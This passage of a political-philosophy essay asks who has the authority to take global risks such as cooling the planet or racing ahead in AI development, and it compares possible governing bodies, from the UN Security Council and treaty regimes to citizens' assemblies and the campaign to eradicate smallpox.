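Parry partly defends the restrictive version by arguing that rescuers need the consent of the people they mean to rescue. This requirement is hard to apply to groups. In one example, kidnappers are torturing ten members of a religious community, and Rachael can shoot the kidnappers. Eight of the ten refuse to let her because they reject all violence, and two want to be rescued. Parry thinks she may shoot, since the eight can decide about their own lives but not about the other two. But if one willing victim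 is enough, the consent requirement rules out almost nothing, because any country that wanted to cool the planet could find somebody abroad who wanted it too.

Parry answers that wars, unlike Rachael's shots, usually endanger the people they are meant to help. Rescuers also have a weaker excuse for harming bystanders if the people they mean to help do not want the help. Both points apply even more strongly to cooling the planet, because nobody can do it only for those who agree. Lack of authority is therefore a serious objection to an act that works by exposing everybody to risk, though it matters little in a rescue that harms only the kidnappers.

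That objection is not absolute. If cooling were certain to save a hundred million people and kill a thousand, it would be hard to tell the country to ground its aircraft. But nobody could be that certain, and a government whose own people were dying would be a poor judge of the risk to others.

Parry's defence of the permissive version relies on Raz. A mistaken order may sometimes bind soldiers if the mistake is not obvious and they generally cause less wrongful harm by obeying than by using their own judgement. A pilot flying for a well-informed international body might be in that position. This argument does not support a country acting alone. Parry suspects that many states would fail the test even with their own soldiers. Even if a state has authority over its pilots, that does not give it authority over the farmers they fly over.

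### Revolution and emergency

Smith thinks Oceania might still be permitted to act, as a revolutionary. The countries with the highest emissions have power over vulnerable countries without having to answer to them, and there is no lawful way to change this in time. Oceania may therefore violate other people's rights if doing so makes these relations fairer.

The conditions are strict. Oceania must be open and sincere about its aims. It must give other vulnerable countries, especially those that the cooling might harm, a real part in the decision, which rules out acting alone. It must also accept sacrifices, such as cooling the planet less than it would like and building more sea walls. Finally, the revolution must succeed in making the world order fairer. If it doesn't, the harm was wrong, even if success had looked likely.

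Smith hopes the cooling would give Oceania enough bargaining power to succeed. Once the world depended on the cooling, rich countries would have to cut their emissions or fear what would happen if Oceania stopped it. But Oceania would be threatening everybody, including the vulnerable countries it claimed to represent, which would be least able to cope with a sudden rise in temperature.

The success condition also means that nobody can know at takeoff whether Oceania has permission. Smith accepts that other countries might not be wrong to resist. Authority would give them a duty not to interfere, so Oceania lacks authority at the start.

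A later outline, *Who May Geoengineer II*, adds that the countries with the strongest claim to act, such as the Marshall Islands, are the least able to. They could delegate the job to someone richer, as Estonia relies on NATO for its defence. But Smith doubts that the Marshall Islands could control the European Union or SpaceX. The islands also cannot delegate authority they don't have, such as authority over the Indian monsoon.

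Mittiga argues for putting safety first in an emergency by distinguishing two kinds of legitimacy. "Foundational" legitimacy depends on keeping citizens safe, now and in the future, while "contingent" legitimacy depends on using power in ways people find acceptable, which today usually means respecting democracy and individual rights. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, many people accepted that foundational legitimacy mattered more. Mittiga suggests limiting emergency measures to those that are necessary, have a reasonable chance of working and go no further than the emergency requires.

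In a review of Mittiga's later book, *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, Brinkmann (2025) doubts that safety and acceptability can be separated so neatly. Citizens disagree about how much danger is too much, so a government cannot decide what counts as safe without asking what they will accept. Mittiga's test also seems to make Bangladesh's government illegitimate if it cannot protect people from climate change, even though other countries caused most of the problem.

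Lazar and Wallace (2025) argue in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* that emergency powers are for sudden and temporary dangers that leave no time for ordinary laws. Climate change is urgent, but there is time to legislate. Democracies could act and often choose not to, so overriding them means rejecting their decision. This is a strong reply to proposals to suspend democracy in Germany or Canada, but a weaker one to the country facing a lethal summer. Its citizens cannot vote in Germany or Canada, and they will die whether the rest of the world is unable or merely unwilling to help.

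But as Brinkmann notes, it is unclear what Mittiga's approach implies for how states should treat each other. A government's duty to protect its own citizens explains why it must act, but not why foreigners must bear the consequences. Similarly, a bodyguard's duty to protect a client does not permit pushing a stranger in front of a bullet.

The country's best defence may be an excuse, in which it admits that the act was wrong but argues that the country deserves little blame. The excuse would be stronger if the country had asked others first, used as little cooling as possible, shared its data, and offered to pay for the damage and hand over control.

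### "If we do not, someone worse will"

AI companies and supporters of geoengineering sometimes justify going ahead by pointing to a more dangerous rival. This argument works only if the rival really intends to act, going first prevents or improves what the rival does, and whoever goes first stays more careful than the rival under pressure.

The argument for acting first fails for METI, since sending a message to a star does not stop anyone else from sending a worse one. It is stronger for cooling the planet, which has only one average temperature, so a country that is satisfied with an existing programme has less reason to start its own. AI is in between. The leading company may influence industry standards and have a few months to prepare defences, but it also shows its rivals what is possible.

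Fear that a rival will act first can itself cause a race. Suppose two laboratories would each get 10 units of benefit if both waited and 2 if both rushed. If only one rushed, it would get 6 and the other nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the other laboratory rushes. Waiting is then worth 10(1 − *p*), and rushing is worth 6(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, so rushing is better if *p* is more than two thirds. If each laboratory thinks the other is 70% likely to rush, both will rush and both will think they were right about the other, although each would have been better off if both had waited. Good inspections could have prevented this by letting each laboratory check whether the other was waiting.

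If rushing alone were worth 12 instead of 6, each laboratory would do better by rushing, whatever the other did. The argument would then be true, and reassurance would not stop the race; only an enforceable agreement would.

Countries often can't tell which situation they are in, and talking about rivals can make things worse. Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, report that American legislators have often asked whether rival powers are researching the technology rather than whether it would help the climate. They warn of a race for reasons that have little to do with climate protection. If the United States started a programme as insurance against a Chinese one, China could easily decide to start its own in response.

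Even a real rival does not justify developing AI as fast as possible. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that can delay by up to a year. This limit comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the leading country's head start over its nearest rival at roughly twelve months. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A company could cut this to 8% within the year by first putting all its computing power into safety research, then continuing some of that research while developing its models.

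The result depends heavily on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If the research provided less than 57% of the protection the scenario assumes, no policy could both keep the risk below Gan's monthly limit and meet the deadline. The model also treats the rival's speed as fixed, although a rival might respond to a pause by slowing down or by trying harder to take the lead. But the model shows that a company with a year's lead should explain why it isn't using that year.

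If a company is right that a more harmful competitor would otherwise act first, that may excuse what it does, much as we might forgive an official who stays in a corrupt ministry to keep out a worse successor. But doing less harm than a competitor does not give the company authority to act, because the people at risk chose neither company.

A company that races only because of its rivals should be willing to stop if they do. It should therefore say publicly what agreement it would accept and let inspectors check that it complies.

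## Which institutions could decide for humanity?

If an AI company offered to stop provided its rivals did too, no existing body would have clear authority to check that the rivals had stopped. No body has clear authority to give a country permission to cool the planet either. Several might acquire such authority, and political philosophers have proposed standards for judging them.

### What would give a global body the right to decide

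Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when a body such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) or the UN Security Council has the right to rule, by which they mean both legitimacy and authority. They argue that the body need not be fully just, because people disagree too much about justice to require that, and because withholding support from every imperfect institution would hardly make the world more just.

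The simplest standard for an institution's legitimacy is that states have consented to it. Buchanan and Keohane reject this standard because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrants a veto. Defenders of the requirement say it protects weak countries from strong ones, but Buchanan and Keohane think weak countries usually have more to fear from strong ones acting outside international institutions than within them.

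Buchanan and Keohane give more weight to the consent of democratic states than to state consent in general, but they don't think it is enough to make a global body legitimate. Staying out of the WTO would harm a small democracy so much that its consent to join is hardly voluntary. International officials also make many decisions that voters have little control over. And democratic governments answer to their own citizens, who tend to be richer than most of humanity, so a body that answered only to those governments could easily neglect the poorest people. Buchanan and Keohane still presume that a global body is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They allow exceptions, since a democracy fighting an unjust war could not make a body illegitimate merely by objecting to being restrained.

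This presumption gives too little weight to people in undemocratic countries when the whole planet is at risk. China's 1.4 billion people would have no government whose consent counted. A dictator has no right to accept a deadly risk on their behalf, but refusing a risk usually takes less authority than accepting one, so there is a case for giving such a government's refusal more weight than its agreement. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer seem closer to right in wanting any body that approved climate experiments to have the support of the larger undemocratic states.

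Democratic consent is only one part of what Buchanan and Keohane call the Complex Standard. A legitimate body should also meet three substantive conditions:

- It does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security and subsistence.
- It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better.
- It roughly follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals.

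They illustrate the last condition with the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food in the 1990s. More than half the companies involved paid kickbacks or illegal surcharges to Saddam Hussein's circle. A body that fails one condition may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad and it is able and willing to improve.

Finally, the body must be open to challenge. Outsiders can tell whether it is withholding evidence, even though they often can't judge whether it is doing any good. Buchanan and Keohane compare a body that withholds evidence to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. Independent groups should be able to question both the body's results and whom it answers to. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors.

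Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, also thinks international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are not democratic and did not result from a fair agreement. On this view, people in different countries do not yet depend on each other enough for justice to require a common legal order with far less state sovereignty. That may be right about trade, but cooling the planet is a harder case because no country can opt out of another's cooling.

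The Complex Standard relies heavily on institutions learning from their mistakes. A trade body can change a bad rule the next year, but a body that wrongly approved a message to another star, or the creation of mirror life, would discover its mistake too late to correct it. It would therefore have to meet the standard's conditions before approving anything irreversible, rather than promise to improve later.

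### Five candidates

The table compares five kinds of body that might make these decisions. "Yes" here means permission that outsiders would be legally required to respect.

| Body | Whom does it represent? | Can it say no? | Can it say yes? | How fast is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 15 governments, five of them with a veto | Yes, for all UN members | Probably, if it finds a threat to peace | Days, if nobody uses a veto |
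| General Assembly | 193 governments, one vote each | Only as a recommendation | Only as a recommendation | Months or years |
| Treaty body | The governments that have joined | Yes, for members, if the treaty allows | Yes, for members, if the treaty allows | Years to create, then usually one meeting a year |
| Club of capable states | Its members' governments | Yes, for its own members | No, though its members could go ahead anyway | Weeks or months, if they agree |
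| Global citizens' assembly | A small sample of humanity | Only as advice | Only as advice | Months |

The UN Security Council is the only institution that can already give orders to every government. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required all states to make financing terrorism a crime. In 2004 it required them to stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could probably ban a dangerous kind of pathogen research in the same way, by declaring it a threat to international peace.

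The UN Security Council's five permanent members have only about a quarter of the world's people, and none of them is in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. The council also cannot stop the United States or China from cooling the planet, because each has a veto. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the council accepts stopping mass violations of human rights as one of its main goals, so it is less legitimate if its decision procedure keeps it from doing so. It would have the same defect if it had to protect the world's climate from its own permanent members.

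The UN General Assembly includes nearly every country, but Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has as many votes as India. Countries with less than a tenth of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority. The Assembly's resolutions mostly do not bind states. In 2005, after four years of talks failed to produce a treaty, it called on governments to prohibit human cloning that was incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against the resolution and continued to allow scientists to clone embryos for research.

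A treaty body can do much better if governments give it the power. Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can speed up the cuts by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The faster cuts bind even countries that voted against them. The parties can also permit exceptions for essential uses. This system is probably the nearest thing to a global licence for changing the stratosphere, but the parties already agreed on the aim, and industry was finding substitutes.

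Governments at the UN climate talks make their main decisions by consensus. The University of Amsterdam reported that the November 2026 conference in Antalya ended without its main decision because the European Union, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. The consensus rule gives a country as small as the Marshall Islands real influence, but it would also make it very hard for such a conference to authorise anything as controversial as cooling the planet.

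A club of capable states would avoid this problem by leaving most countries out. Such a club matters because a few powerful governments are the most likely to seize control of the climate; the Salata Institute reported that rogue players are unlikely to do so. A club of the United States and China would represent only about a fifth of humanity, and Lazard warns that governments and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage. But the two countries could do a lot of good by agreeing not to act, and they wouldn't need anyone else's permission to do that.

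### A hundred people chosen by lottery

The Global Assembly of 2021 tried to represent people instead of governments. Its organisers picked 100 places by a lottery that favoured densely populated areas, and local groups found several candidates near each place. A second lottery then chose 100 members who roughly matched the world's population in sex, age, region, education and attitudes to climate change. Working mostly online and with interpreters, they spent 68 hours over 11 weeks discussing how humanity could deal with the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively.

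The assembly's members presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, before they had finished meeting. Their requests included laws against severe damage to nature. The UN Secretary-General praised the assembly, but the governments in Glasgow had no duty to answer it, and there is little sign that it changed their decisions.

A farmer in Niger had as good a chance of a seat in the assembly as a software engineer in California, which is true of no other body in the table. The members also had no investors or voters to please. But with one member for every 80 million people, small groups are unlikely to get a seat. The Sámi, who number about 80,000, would have roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance. The organisers of such an assembly also choose the question and the experts, and the people it is meant to speak for cannot remove its members.

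A citizens' assembly would probably be more useful advising a body with power than replacing one. It could examine whether the public would accept a risk. Governments could promise in advance to reply publicly, which the Glasgow conference had not promised to do.

### What happened with smallpox

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's member states, has come closest to making an irreversible decision for humanity. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the assembly eradicate smallpox. It agreed in 1959, but the effort received little money. In 1966 the assembly approved a special budget of about $2.4 million a year, with two votes more than it needed.

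Smallpox was then infecting perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year. The last person to catch it naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

The assembly could not force any country to vaccinate its people. Its decision had effect mainly because nearly every government wanted the same result. The Soviet Union gave huge amounts of vaccine, the United States gave money and staff, and national health services did most of the work. Rich countries gained too, because they could stop vaccinating their own children. Governments could also count cases to see whether the programme was working. But governments' agreement did not mean that everyone consented. In the last years of the campaign in India and Bangladesh, vaccinators sometimes used force on people who refused.

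The assembly has had much less success deciding what to do with the remaining virus. By the mid-1980s laboratories had destroyed or handed over their samples, leaving two official stocks, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 1996 the assembly recommended destroying both on 30 June 1999. In 1999 it postponed this until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it allowed the two countries to keep the virus for research without setting a new date. In 2011 it reaffirmed that the two countries should eventually destroy their stocks, but in 2014 its members again could not agree on a date.

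There are sensible arguments both for keeping the remaining stocks of smallpox virus and for destroying them. Scientists have used the virus to test drugs and vaccines that would be needed if somebody had a secret stock, and destroying it would be hard to undo. But keeping it risks another laboratory escape like the one that killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer, in Birmingham, England, in 1978. Destruction offers less security than it used to, because a skilled team could probably recreate smallpox. Canadian scientists have already built the related horsepox virus from pieces of DNA that they ordered from a company.

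The assembly stalled because the two countries with the virus wanted to keep it and nobody could take it from them. But it did get them to let a WHO committee review their research and inspectors visit both laboratories. This case is a useful precedent for supervising dangerous work, but a much weaker one for approving a new danger, because eradication removed a threat that almost nobody wanted to keep, while cooling the planet would leave some countries worse off.

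### Three simulated crises

ARIA, the British research agency, funded three two-day simulations of how governments might negotiate over cooling the planet. Danielle Young of the University of Leeds led them with colleagues from two London universities. In total, 35 academics, campaigners, policy experts and practitioners from several countries played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and red lines. The setting had international tensions similar to today's.

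The participants did not agree on a framework for governing stratospheric particles in any of the three exercises. Rivalry and concern for sovereignty drove the negotiations more than concern about the climate did. The participants had no agreed line between research and deployment, and governments used the confusion to protect experiments at home. The other players often overlooked the scientists, especially early on, and misinformation made agreement harder. Countries that could not produce, interpret and check evidence for themselves were at a disadvantage throughout.

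The design probably affected this result. In *Exploring failure and frustration* (BISA, 2026), a description of their method for a British International Studies Association conference, the organisers say they wanted to explore where governance might fail, not push the players towards an ideal solution. Möller and Young also argue that researchers should take competition between countries as their starting point. That may be realistic, but players who start out as rivals are less likely to cooperate.

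The three failed simulations are not enough to estimate how likely a real agreement is. Even if talks like these succeeded half the time, three in a row would fail about once in eight tries. The players also were not diplomats with years to bargain, and no real country stood to lose its harvest. The simulations can still show how talks might break down, including problems that planners had not thought of. Real governments have had similar trouble at the UN Environment Assembly.

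The simulations also suggested first steps, including shared principles for research, better monitoring and investment in countries' own scientific expertise. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) reached similar conclusions from a companion exercise, in which more than 250 people helped develop four scenarios set in 2036. It argues that independent monitoring would be useful to every country, whatever its view of the technology. In one scenario, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can check whether the accusation is true. Better monitoring would not settle who has the right to decide, but any institution would need it to enforce a decision.

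### The new bodies and their powers

The UN has begun to build something similar for AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks and reports every year, but it may not prescribe policy. Governments, companies and others discuss AI at the dialogue, which is scheduled to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military uses of AI.

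Neither can inspect a company, demand its test results or stop a release. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, cast one of the two votes against. The panel may still help governments that have no AI experts of their own. They can read a report that no company wrote, which would make them stronger negotiators if serious talks ever began.

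The Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform, which DSG lists among its projects, is in an even weaker position, because a non-profit cannot license or forbid an experiment. Any standards the platform sets will bind only the researchers and funders who accept them. The platform could gain influence if large funders refused to pay for projects that broke its rules, much as American grant conditions apply to laboratories abroad, but privately funded companies such as Stardust could still ignore it.

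### Would a body with real power be a danger in itself?

All these bodies are either weak or unable to restrain the strongest states, and some people think that is good. Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a single world monarchy would turn into a "soulless despotism". No one could flee a bad government that ruled the whole planet. A body that decided only about the stratosphere would be far less powerful than a world government, but a country or company that gained control of it could still change everyone's weather.

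Some opponents of solar geoengineering worry, more immediately, that a body able to approve it would make its use more likely. Governments that would not dare to cool the planet on their own authority might do so with official permission.

The main reply is that the dangerous power already exists. Laboratories, AI companies and governments with aircraft can act now, and a common body would at least make them ask permission. It would also reduce the unilateralist's curse, which is the tendency for a harmful action to go ahead when many actors could each take it alone and only one needs to misjudge it as beneficial. This is a good argument if the body can stop projects. If it can approve them but not prevent them, it would make them look more respectable while providing very little protection.

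In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, with inspectors and punishments that no country could veto. The Americans would give up their own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The Soviet fear of domination was reasonable, as was the American fear that a weaker authority could not detect cheating.

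How much power such a body needs depends partly on how easy the act is to hide. A fleet of a hundred aircraft spraying particles for years to cool the planet would be hard to miss, so inspectors wouldn't need to enter people's homes and offices. A small laboratory altering a virus is much easier to conceal, and policing every such laboratory could require the kind of surveillance Bostrom has discussed. A body that controls pathogens or AI could therefore become more oppressive than one that controls cooling, even if both had the same legal powers.

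One way to limit the danger is to let the body refuse projects but not start or run them. That would work fairly well for interstellar messages and mirror life, where a refusal leaves everyone as they were. It would not be safe once a cooling programme had started. Möller and Young point out that threatening to withhold a powerful technology can coerce other countries, and a body that could refuse to renew the programme's licence could threaten the whole world with termination shock.
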